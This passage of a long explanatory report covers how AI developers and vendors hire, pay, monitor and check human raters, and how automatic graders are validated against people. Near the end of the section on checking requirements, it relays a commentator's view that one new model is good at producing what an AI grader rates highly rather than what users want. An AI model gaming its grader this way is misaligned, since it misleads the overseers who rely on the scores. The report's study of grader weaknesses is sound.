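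Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises in a straight line with measured quality. They calculated how far the company falls short of the result it could get if it saw effort directly. With $n$ checked items, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}} \quad\text{for a pass-or-fail bonus, and}\quad \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{for straight-line pay}$$

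Increasing the test from 25 items to 100 would cut the shortfall by about 58% with the bonus and 75% with straight-line pay, if these rates already hold for such small tests. An earlier theoretical result favoured pass-or-fail bonuses, but it assumed that people choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The newer model allows them to reduce their effort by any amount.

The form of pay affects how much a rater gains by improving. For example, a vendor could pay a $50 bonus for getting at least 41 of 50 test items right, or $1 for each right answer. A rater who improves from 90% to 95% accuracy can expect to earn about $1.20 more with the bonus and $2.50 more with payment per answer. The bonus gives a stronger incentive to raters close to the pass mark, since going from 85% to 90% is worth about $9, so a vendor that mainly wants to bring weak raters up to standard may still prefer it. Both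 papers' results on pay are mathematical, so a vendor should try either scheme on real raters before relying on it.

### Audits, repeated items and other raters

An audit covers real work, including hard cases that nobody thought to put in a test. But if a lawyer gets one rating in ten wrong, a lead who rechecks ten of that lawyer's ratings has a 35% chance of finding no mistakes. A small audit is therefore a poor basis for deciding whom to drop.

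An auditor and a careful rater may prefer different responses on matters of taste, so *How Humans Help LLMs* also favours repeating pairs to check whether raters agree with themselves. Suppose one rater reads 80% of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest, while two careful people agree 76% of the time. A careful auditor would agree with this rater on about 71% of pairs, only 5 points less than with a fully careful rater. If the rater's careful judgements don't change, their two sets of answers would match on 82% of repeated pairs, compared with 100% for someone who is always careful. This 18-point gap is easier to detect with few items than the 5-point gap.

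Even careful raters change their minds, so they will score below 100% on a consistency check. The check also wouldn't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, because that rater's answers would be perfectly consistent.

Raters who take the same shortcut can also agree well with other raters. In the earlier example, two raters each preferred version B 80% of the time and agreed with each other on 76% of pairs. If B were always longer, somebody who picked the longer response without reading would agree with each of them 80% of the time. A lawyer who noticed errors that the others had missed would agree with them less often. When a person's agreement is low, it is therefore better to read some of their ratings than to remove them automatically.

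Random clicking is easier to catch than deliberate sabotage. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, of either paying "zero attention to the results" and choosing randomly or deliberately picking the worst output. With two choices per item, a random clicker has about a 1% chance of passing the nine-out-of-ten test, but a saboteur who recognises the test items can pass it easily.

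The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The contractor was about right for a simple count of wins, since one person clicking at random among 40 generalists would lower B's expected share from 55% to 54.9%. Random clicking would matter much more if that person were the only one rating a group of items that the client used to check an automatic grader.

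### Time limits

Vendors that pay by the hour have reason to set a target time, because slow raters otherwise cost more for the same work. A minimum time can also identify raters who answer too quickly to have read the responses.

Raters often complain that their time targets are too short. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that the timer for some Google raters had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said projects became more demanding while the time allowed shrank. The target for one retail expert looking for requests a model would fail fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half.

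Sometimes the guidelines tell raters that they don't need to check facts thoroughly. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes instructions for rating Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Raters were to use their "current knowledge or quick web search" and were told, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, they had to judge Bard's dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. Raters who followed these instructions did nothing wrong, but a client shouldn't assume that they verified the medical facts.

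Short limits very plausibly make ratings less accurate. A lawyer who needs ten minutes to look up a deposit deadline can meet a five-minute limit by not looking it up, and the timer won't show that the lawyer skipped this step. But these accounts come from workers, and none includes measurements of accuracy before and after a limit changed. Workers may also get faster at some tasks with practice without becoming less accurate.

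A vendor could measure the effect of time pressure quite easily by randomly assigning 40 raters ten minutes per task and another 40 five minutes, then mixing the same 25 test items into everyone's work. With 1,000 test answers from each group, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% would be clearly larger than chance. The test items need to include claims that take time to check, because raters under pressure may still do well on questions they can answer at a glance.

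### Monitoring software and performance scores

Dzieza describes Chris, a television producer who worked for Mercor. A program called Insightful on his computer tracked his working time to the second, and Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. If Chris didn't type for a few minutes, a message appeared asking whether he had been working. He saw colleagues mention in the group chat that they had exceeded the target on a tricky task, and they were gone by the next day.

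Chris began switching the program off while reading instructions, and worked unpaid after reaching the target time. The vendor's records would then have shown him finishing on time. If many people do this, managers may conclude that the target is realistic and shorten it again, even though the work takes longer than anyone is paid for. Monitoring is meant to count hours accurately, but penalties for long hours give workers a reason to hide some of them.

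The vendors told Dzieza that they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop raters from using AI, which the vendors forbid. Those are real concerns for a business that sells human judgment by the hour. Screen records can show that a rater had a chatbot open or spent no time on the page with the guidelines. It is much harder to tell from these records whether a rater is thinking or idle, since a lawyer considering whether a clause is enforceable may not touch the keyboard for five minutes.

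In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb challenged this sort of monitoring on Outlier, the platform where Scale AI's freelancers train models, with five complaints in four countries under EU data protection law (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays details from Reuters. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and face video, and the complaints allege that the platform repeated these checks without explanation.

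Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing. The complaints concern whether the monitoring is lawful, not whether it improves the ratings. A vendor could check the effect on ratings by comparing the test results of monitored and unmonitored raters on the same project.

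Vendors may also combine several measures into one performance score. Take a score that gives 40% of the weight to accuracy on test items, 30% to agreement with other raters and 30% to speed:

| Rater | Test accuracy | Agreement | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lawyer | 95 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Quick lawyer | 85 | 85 | 100 | 89.5 |

If the vendor drops everyone below 85, it loses the more accurate lawyer. The score also doesn't account for difficulty, and the careful lawyer may be slow because they answer the hardest questions best and so keep getting them. A vendor could require a minimum accuracy before it considers speed, and compare speeds only on similar tasks. Raters should be able to see each component of the score, since the careful lawyer can't tell what to change from a total of 80.

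### Raters who secretly use AI

Some projects allow AI assistance, but undisclosed use misleads the client, who thinks it is buying a person's own judgment. If three raters put the same pair into the same chatbot, the client pays for three opinions and gets something closer to one. The raters would probably agree more often, and they might also do better on test items, because a strong model can answer questions about housing law better than a generalist can. Test items and agreement rates are therefore poor ways to detect AI use.

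Answers that a rater gets from an AI are unsuitable for checking an automatic grader, even if they are more accurate than the rater's own, because the client would unknowingly be comparing one AI model with another. Developers also worry about model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text.

Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox in September 2026 that undisclosed AI use was common. One said they saw people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. These are impressions, and counting removals wouldn't give the true rate either, because the count leaves out anyone the vendor fails to catch.

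Cox also obtained instructions for the reviewers who look for AI use. Reviewers may not use detection programs such as GPTZero, which the instructions call unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of the work, including signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They may not tell a rater why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

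Judging by such signs will produce false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers correctly identify 70 of them but also suspect 5% of the honest raters. Of the 115 suspects, 45 (39%) are innocent. If only 20 raters use AI and the reviewers are equally accurate, 49 of the 63 suspects (78%) are innocent. Project rules can make this worse, because a rater who obeyed Fowler's managers and copied justifications from the guidelines would write repetitive, formulaic comments.

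Keeping the signs secret may help catch cheaters, but it leaves an innocent rater unable to answer the accusation. A fairer check would be to ask the rater to explain a few recent decisions in a short call, or to do some similar tasks live. A lawyer who really assessed the deposit answer should be able to explain why the deadline was a problem. The vendor could suspend new tasks in the meantime without deleting the rater's account or past ratings.

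Tight targets give people a reason to break the rule. After the retail expert's target fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write a request the model couldn't handle. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and had it make the text more human. One contractor who lost a job over AI use told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said the work brought no joy. These cases make it plausible that pressure increases AI use, though boredom and easy access to chatbots probably contribute too. A vendor that runs the timer experiment could also survey raters anonymously and compare how many in each group admit to using AI.

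### Removal without an explanation

Mercor told Cox that it removes an expert as soon as it confirms AI use. But workers often don't learn why they have lost access. In the essay extract on Longreads, Fowler describes joining and losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. The task screen, chat channel and shared documents would disappear with "No warning. No explanation." Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

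Some removals may have nothing to do with work quality. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products said they were dismissed without warning in August 2025. Workers alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. A rater whose account disappears can't tell whether the cause was a failed test, suspected AI use, the end of the project or a complaint about pay.

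The client, like the rater, may not know why the rater was removed, and the reason affects what the client should do with that person's ratings. If the rater was clicking at random, the client should discard them. If the project ended or the vendor wanted fewer people, the ratings are as good as they were before. The client could ask the vendor to record the reason and evidence for each removal, and to let the rater see both and reply.

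Letting people who fail the ten-item test take another with new items would prevent many wrongful removals. Only about 7% of raters who are right 90% of the time would fail both tests. But the retest would also raise the pass rate to 28% for raters who are right 70% of the time. A vendor that can supply 40 more items would do better to give them to raters whose accuracy is in doubt and judge all 50 answers together.

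## AI assistance for raters and automatic graders

When raters secretly consult a chatbot, the client can't tell which answers came from it. A client that uses AI openly knows which judgments came from a model and can measure the model's mistakes. How much human work the open use of AI saves depends on which decisions people still make.

### Three ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the AI model does | What people still do | Main danger |
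|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels | Proposes an answer for every item | Decide every item | They accept wrong suggestions |
| Grading with a human check | Grades every item | Rate a sample and decide whether the grades are good enough | The sample misses a fault |
| Human-written rubrics | Applies the criteria to every response | Decide what a good response must contain | The rubric omits something, or the model misapplies it |

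With suggested labels, a lawyer on the tenant project might open the deposit question and find version A's 30-day deadline already highlighted as a serious error. The lawyer still has to decide whether the label is right, so the client saves only some of the time spent looking for errors, though it may also be able to hire fewer experts. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on data labelling, Beck (2025) found that AI labels checked by non-experts could replace much of the experts' work, even for a specialised task such as finding emissions figures in company reports. For satellite images, using the model's own uncertainty estimates helped.

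If the AI model grades everything, people have to check the responses it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the grader reads all 800 tenant responses, flags 100 for serious legal errors and misses 20 errors among the other 700. A lawyer who rereads only the flagged responses won't find those 20. A random check of 50 unflagged responses has a 22% chance of missing all 20, and checking 150 reduces that chance to less than 1%.

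With rubrics, people make the hard decisions before grading starts. This is largely why MKA's automatic grader matched experts much more often than GDPval's, which had to choose between whole pieces of work. Some contractors who do this work fear they are training their replacements.

### Accepting a suggested answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A lawyer who would have marked a wrong deadline without help may let it pass if the screen shows "no errors found".

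Beck's explanation comes from survey research, where one person often checks another's coding of an answer. In this account, people save effort by accepting what is in front of them, rely on shortcuts, trust sources they like, and assume that a system's output follows some logic. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a revised version of the dissertation's experiment on this. The researchers showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled every mistake. They measured accuracy on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

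| Fault in the suggestion | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

If an AI model suggested wrong labels for 40 of the 400 tenant questions, raters who caught 77% of the wrong labels would leave about 9 in place, and raters who caught 31% would leave about 28. Unsupported legal claims are more like the faults caught 31% of the time, because the rater has to apply a rule to a sentence that looks normal.

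Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, letting more errors through but wrongly rejecting fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was therefore no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the other half), and a regression showed no difference. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Surprisingly, it also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

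Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other trait of sceptical people may explain the result.

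The experiment doesn't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers, because every participant saw them. Participants probably missed some errors because the task was difficult. On one table where the suggestion was correct but seeing why required specialist knowledge, only 21% of participants accepted it, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI.

Suggested labels also make agreement between raters harder to interpret. Beck warns that agreement can overstate quality when raters have all seen the same suggestion. Suppose two lawyers see the same 40 wrong suggestions and each independently accepts 70% of them. They will agree on the wrong answer about 20 times, and those cases won't go to an adjudicator. Short time limits may make this worse. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which anchoring increased when people had less time to decide.

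### Reducing the influence of suggestions

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, designed its review screen to discourage reviewers from accepting AI suggestions too readily. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes the agency's system for testing chatbots such as an HR assistant. The screen shows the reviewer an AI model's suggested label and highlights the relevant claims. The reviewer has to choose a label from the rubric's options and can't simply approve or reject the suggestion.

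This makes agreeing take about as much effort as disagreeing, which is sensible given what happened when Beck and colleagues made rejection more work. But the reviewer still sees the suggestion first and can select the same label. The three-week pilot had eight testers and about 40 human-reviewed outputs, and it didn't test whether the design made labels more accurate. Five of the six people who answered a questionnaire said the system made their evaluations more efficient.

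Kaleidoscope then uses the reviewers' labels to test up to three automatic graders, and only those with a macro F1 above 0.5 can vote on the final score. F1 combines two proportions for each label: the share of items given the label that should have it, and the share of items that should have the label that were given it. Macro F1 averages F1 over all labels. If no grader passes, the system withholds the automatic score and requests more human review.

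The threshold of 0.5 excludes a grader that answers "yes" to everything, but is otherwise low. On a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, a grader that tossed a coin would pass about half the time. Tan and colleagues tell teams to choose a threshold that suits their risks. The test labels are a more serious problem, because reviewers choose them after seeing an AI suggestion. If reviewers lean towards the suggestion, a grader that makes similar mistakes will look more accurate than it is.

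Having people judge first is the surest way to avoid this. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 615 questions from business school cases. Software turned the instructors' solutions into rubrics, and an AI model graded the answers. For some of the questions, three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded the answers before seeing any automatic rubric or score, so the AI couldn't influence their criteria or marks.

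When the two scores for an answer differ, though, the cause may be the rubric or the marking. A client could find out which by having the annotators grade the answer again with the AI's rubric, still without seeing the AI's marks. Patel and colleagues also set out to check only whether automatic scores rise and fall with human ones. A grader that gave every answer ten points too many would pass that check and still rank models correctly, but a client couldn't use its scores to decide whether a chatbot was good enough to release.

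How the client totals the marks also affects how much grading errors distort the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average but all of them on only 49.6% of the questions. If a rubric has ten criteria and the grader wrongly fails 2% of those that an answer meets, a perfect answer loses 2% on average under partial credit, but about 18% of perfect answers will fail to get full marks.

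The tenant project could have lawyers record their own marks, then show them the AI's and let them change their minds. The client should keep both sets. This method saves no time on the first reading, but the AI may point out errors that the lawyers missed. If the client needs to save time, it can show suggestions on most items and hide them on a random 50. It could also plant about 20 wrong suggestions to see how many each lawyer accepts.

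### Validating an automatic grader

Before relying on an automatic grader, a client needs to test it on its own kind of task.

1. **Collect human ratings without AI help.** At least two people should independently rate a random sample of real items, without seeing the grader's answers. The client can add rare or difficult cases, but should report them separately. It should adjust the grader's instructions on one part of this reference set and test them on another, because instructions can fit the quirks of the items used to write them.

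2. **Compare the grader with a person on equal terms.** The client measures how often two people agree, and how often the grader agrees with one person. It shouldn't compare the grader with a majority of several people and then use agreement between two individuals as the target.

3. **Look at the direction of the errors.** The client counts how often the grader is too strict and too lenient, and checks whether its mistakes favour one version, length, topic or style.

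4. **Test again after changes.** A new grader or new instructions can go back to the old reference set. A new version of the chatbot needs fresh human ratings of its own responses, because it may make mistakes that the old set doesn't contain.

The second step matters because a majority is more accurate than one person. Suppose each person independently picks the better of A and B 86% of the time. Two people then agree 76% of the time. Suppose a grader, also independent, is right only 80% of the time. It agrees with one person 72% of the time, but with the majority of three people 77% of the time. That 77% appears to beat the human figure of 76%, although the grader is less accurate than any of the people. The fair comparison is with a fourth person, who would match the majority 82% of the time.

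For the third step, raw accuracy can hide a completely one-sided grader when one answer is common. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* has 843 human judgments on whether coding agents met particular requirements, and 698 of them are "met". A grader that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met requirements marked met}}{\text{all met requirements}} + \frac{\text{unmet requirements marked unmet}}{\text{all unmet requirements}}\right)$$

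The grader that always answers "met" scores 100% on the first fraction and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

### The same agreement but a different winner

Even a fair comparison with human agreement can miss a bias. In the tenant project, one rater prefers B on 220 of the 400 pairs. A second rater and an automatic grader each match that rater on 304 pairs, or 76%. Each disagrees with the first rater on the other 96, but they differ in how often those disagreements favour A or B.

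| | Second rater | Automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 172 | 134 |
| Both choose A | 132 | 170 |
| First rater chooses B, the other chooses A | 48 | 86 |
| First rater chooses A, the other chooses B | 48 | 10 |
| Total for B | 220 | 144 |

The second rater's disagreements cancel out, so B still wins by 220 to 180. The grader's disagreements mostly favour A, perhaps because it rates confident answers more highly, and A wins by 256 to 144. If the client looked only at the 76% agreement rate, it would think the grader was as good as a person and choose the wrong version. Running the grader on more questions wouldn't reduce the bias.

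A random sample of human ratings can correct the total. Let $G_i$ be 1 if the grader picks B on pair $i$ and 0 if it picks A, and let $H_i$ be the same for a person. If $\bar{G}$ is the grader's average over all the pairs and people rate $n$ of them, the corrected share for B is

$$\bar{G} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - G_i)$$

If the grader picks B in 36% of 10,000 pairs, and people pick B 19 percentage points more often than the grader does on a random 100 of those pairs, the corrected estimate of how often people would pick B is 55%.

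The correction removes the bias on average, but a grader this inaccurate saves very little human work. The margin of error is 8.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the 100 human ratings alone. If the grader disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, equally in both directions, the margin would fall to 4.4. A grader can therefore agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be of little use for estimating a win rate.

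### Checking requirements in long records

The rubric-checking paper, from June 2026, is a useful test because its human labels were made with unusual care. The graders decided whether a research report or the full record of a coding agent's actions met one stated requirement. The research reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the coding records about 49,400.

The researchers gave pilot tests to four professional annotation teams for the research reports and five for the coding records. All the annotators had at least an undergraduate education, and those on the coding task also had to understand Python, Linux and technical English. The researchers chose the most accurate team for each task, and both had scored above 90%. Before the main work, the researchers reviewed the pilot errors with these two teams and clarified the guidelines. The final labels came from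 adjudication between the teams and an internal group.

The results below show balanced accuracy against those final labels.

| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal group | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Human average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Best AI model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |

On coding records, the best model was close to the human average but more than five points behind the hired annotators, so a client with well-chosen annotators would have lost accuracy by switching to the model. The human scores are somewhat inflated because any answer both groups agreed on became the final label, even if it was wrong. The researchers also removed ambiguous requirements, so the scores don't measure how graders handle those. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may well have closed the gap.

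The graders made some errors by accepting partial evidence and others by adding conditions that weren't in the rubric. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records but too lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding records and strict about facts and formatting in reports. A client therefore can't assume that a grader will err in the same direction on a new task.

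The three leading models mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, so a vote among different models could remove many of these errors. Taking repeated votes from the same model helps less. Accuracy improved for the first three to five votes, then hardly at all, because repetition can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

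The wording of the instructions had large and inconsistent effects. In tests on a fifth of the data, telling graders to require explicit and complete evidence raised the accuracy of one smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points on coding records, but lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points. Checking four or five requirements in one request made every tested model less accurate on coding records, often by ten points or more. Tan and colleagues also found that graders did much worse when one request covered several criteria, so Kaleidoscope asks about each criterion separately.

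When the researchers also grouped the coding records by the model that had produced them, the rankings of the 18 graders were similar but not identical, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. A client that upgrades its chatbot should therefore check that its grader is still the best one. The new model's outputs may also score well because of the grader's weaknesses. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator known for reviews of new models, writes that he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

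### Judging research proposals

Automatic graders have more trouble when experts can't write down exactly what makes one answer better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that another expert would do so 77% of the time.

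Getting human agreement even that high took a lot of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several proposals for each research question, and four experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a method would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. Discussing the scores and keeping only preferences held with strong confidence raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%.

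These filters select cases that are clear to people, so the 77% agreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary proposals. The filters should also have made the test easier for any model that judged proposals as the experts did. The 77% estimate compares scores from the opposite discussion pair, with a randomly chosen researcher for each proposal. A more common comparison, using one other researcher who scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the proposal pairs.

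With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The test is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 fell short of the experts, but it can't reliably rank the models, most of which scored close to chance. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, by the commenter's calculation, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

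A more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on the research proposals.

AI judgments of novelty also seem unreliable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the test can produce very different verdicts. A client that wants an AI model to judge research should test the model on the exact decision it will make, with the same instructions and tools.

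### Which tenant judgments to automate

For a single choice between A and B, the client should use human raters rather than an automatic grader. Checking the grader would require a reference set, and two lawyers each rating 100 pairs at ten minutes per pair would spend about 33 hours in total on it. That is half the time one lawyer would need to rate all 400 pairs, and the client would still have to correct the grader's mistakes.

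Monthly tests of new versions are a better use for automation, because the client can reuse the rubrics and much of the reference set.

| Judgment | Who should make it in the monthly tests |
|---|---|
| Does the response stay within the word limit? | Ordinary software |
| Does it explain that location matters, distinguish wear from damage, suggest an itemised list and answer directly? | An automatic grader, one criterion at a time, with a human check |
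| Is a legal claim false or unsupported, and is the error serious? | A lawyer |
| Which response has the better tone? | Generalists, until a grader passes validation |
| Does the response feel patronising? | Tenants |

An AI model can still help the lawyers by listing the deadlines, amounts and notice periods in a response without saying whether they are correct. This saves the lawyers time searching, and they still have to judge each item themselves. The list may be incomplete, so the lawyers should read some responses in full before looking at it.

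Lawyers could check 50 random responses from each new version against the rubric criteria without seeing the grader's marks. If the grader passes responses that merely mention a location, the client should clarify the criterion and regrade both the old and new versions. It should also have people compare the versions before each release, because the four criteria don't cover every fault.

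## How clients buy rating work and how the terms reach the rater

The tenant client still needs lawyers and generalists, and it will probably hire them through a vendor. Raters don't usually see the contract between the two companies, but it limits what the vendor can pay them and how long they can spend on a question, and it affects whether anyone pays them to redo rejected work.

### What the contract fixes

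Often there are two documents, a master agreement for the whole relationship and a *statement of work* for each order. Appen's *Terms and Conditions* (2022) for public bodies in Britain follow this pattern, as does Sama's *Master Service Agreement* for image annotation. (Sama was winding down in November 2026, as Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).) A statement of work for the tenant project might contain these terms:

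| Term | Tenant project | What it means for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Three ratings of each of 400 pairs | How much work there is |
| Price | $20 per rating | The most the vendor can pay without a loss |
| Turnaround | Ten working days | Whether the work spills into evenings |
| Acceptance | Client checks 50 ratings within a week | What comes back for correction |
| Rework | Vendor redoes rejected ratings within five days | Whether a second attempt earns anything |
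| Confidentiality | Nobody may name the client or describe the questions | What can go on a CV |

Vendors can charge by quantity, by time or at a fixed fee, and Innodata, a publicly traded vendor, reports using all three. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws on 160 hours that one of the researchers spent observing work at two annotation centres in India in 2022. Clients there paid either for a volume of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day, or for a number of full-time staff, such as 75. If tasks take longer than planned, the vendor loses money on a volume contract, while a client that pays for staff gets fewer finished tasks.

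Both companies therefore care about how long a task takes. At the Indian centres, annotators tried each new kind of task for an hour or so, and the vendor proposed their average as the target, which the client had to approve before work started. On one mapping project, the trial gave a target of 50 tasks an hour, but the client expected 60 to 70. At 70 an hour, an annotator has 51 seconds per task instead of 72. A senior manager at the vendor complained that clients ignore fatigue, which stops annotators from keeping up their first-hour pace for weeks.

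The vendor's managers had a reason to give way, because they wanted more business from the same clients. One client had started with a team of five in 2012 and had more than 1,500 annotators working for it ten years later. Much of this work was simpler than judging chatbots, such as matching products or checking shoppers' bills, but a vendor that wants more chatbot projects has the same reason to give way.

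### Who pays for a rejected batch

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Acceptance Requirements in Service Agreements* (2021), advises companies to agree on how many days the client has to check the work, what grounds the client needs to reject it, how long the vendor has to correct it, and whether the corrected work goes through the same check again.

General service contracts give an idea of the usual answers. Under a clause that appears in 15 contracts in Law Insider's *Common use of Testing and Acceptance Clause in Contracts*, the customer may reject only work that materially departs from the agreed specification. The vendor then has 30 days to correct it, or the customer can reclaim what it paid for that work. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of ACCEPTANCE AND REJECTION Clause in Contracts* makes the seller pay for redelivery and disclose the earlier rejection. Neither clause was written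 for ratings or settles whether the vendor must pay its workers for the second attempt.

For the tenant project, suppose each rating takes 20 minutes, enough time to look up the law and write a reason. Rating each of the 400 pairs three times then takes 400 hours. The vendor charges the equivalent of $60 an hour and pays raters $40, so it collects $24,000, pays out $16,000 and keeps $8,000, from which it must also pay for recruiters, leads and software. If the client rejects a quarter of the ratings, someone has to bear the cost of 100 hours of work.

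| What happens to the rejected ratings | Client pays | Vendor keeps | Raters earn per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays raters to redo them | $24,000 | $4,000 | $40 |
| Raters redo them without pay | $24,000 | $8,000 | $32 |
| Client takes a refund | $18,000 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Client pays for the second attempt | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40 |

It is reasonable for the vendor to pay if it hired careless raters, but the client should pay if it changed its definition of a serious error after the raters had finished. The contract should therefore tie acceptance to the version of the guidelines that the raters had when they did the work.

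The acceptance test also has to suit the question. Digital Divide Data, itself a vendor, warns that a promise of 99% accuracy means little unless both sides measure it in the same way. Suppose 80 of the 800 tenant responses contain a serious legal error. Raters who are 99% accurate mislabel eight responses, and all eight could be ones with a serious error. The vendor would then meet its target while missing a tenth of the errors the client most wants to find.

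An accuracy target for preference ratings can be impossible to meet. Two careful generalists agree on only 76% of the tenant pairs. If the client's checker rates 50 of those pairs and rejects the batch when there are more than five disagreements, the client will reject careful work about 99% of the time. The vendor could pass only by teaching raters to copy the checker's taste. A fairer contract would apply the accuracy target to the lawyers' error marks and check the generalists only for carelessness.

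At one of the Indian centres, the client hadn't ordered any quality control, so the vendor checked every task at its own expense. It reported 99.5% accuracy to the client and used the figure to argue for a larger contract that would pay for checkers. The client had not yet agreed.

### Batches and pauses

In his March 2026 feature, Dzieza attributes the stops and starts in this work to how AI developers use the data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists work until there is enough data for a batch, then stop while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then change the instructions, ask for organic chemists only, decide it has enough data, or give the next order to another vendor.

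Pausing makes sense for the developer, because buying 10,000 tasks before finding out whether the first 1,000 helped would be wasteful. But the chemists earn nothing during the test, and they can't easily commit to other work when the job might resume tomorrow. This helps explain the waiting that workers reported to the Communications Workers of America.

Short deadlines leave more raters waiting for work. Five raters working eight hours a day can finish the 400 hours of tenant work in ten days. If the client wants it in two days, the vendor needs 25 raters. The vendor can't be sure who will be free, so it might sign up 50 and expect half to respond. If all 50 do, each gets one day's work instead of two, then waits for the next batch.

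Katya, the copywriter in Dzieza's account, saw several parts of this cycle at Mercor. Her first project paused two days after she joined, and the vendor cancelled it a few days later. The next offer came at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. Managers on that project announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and people dropped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out.

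Keeping spare contractors costs a vendor very little, since AI interviews are cheap and it doesn't pay them to wait. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that vendors "don't really make promises to people" because developers give vendors little notice. Sometimes a developer doesn't yet know what data it needs, or is comparing suppliers. A purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it.

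The two sides must therefore give unequal notice. Mercor tells contractors on its help page that it can't reactivate an offer they don't accept in time. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that projects can "extend, pause, or end at any time".

Some contracts offer a little more certainty. Under Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, once an annotator accepts a project, its deadlines and pay bind both the annotator and the AI company. This protects the rate for that project but doesn't guarantee another project.

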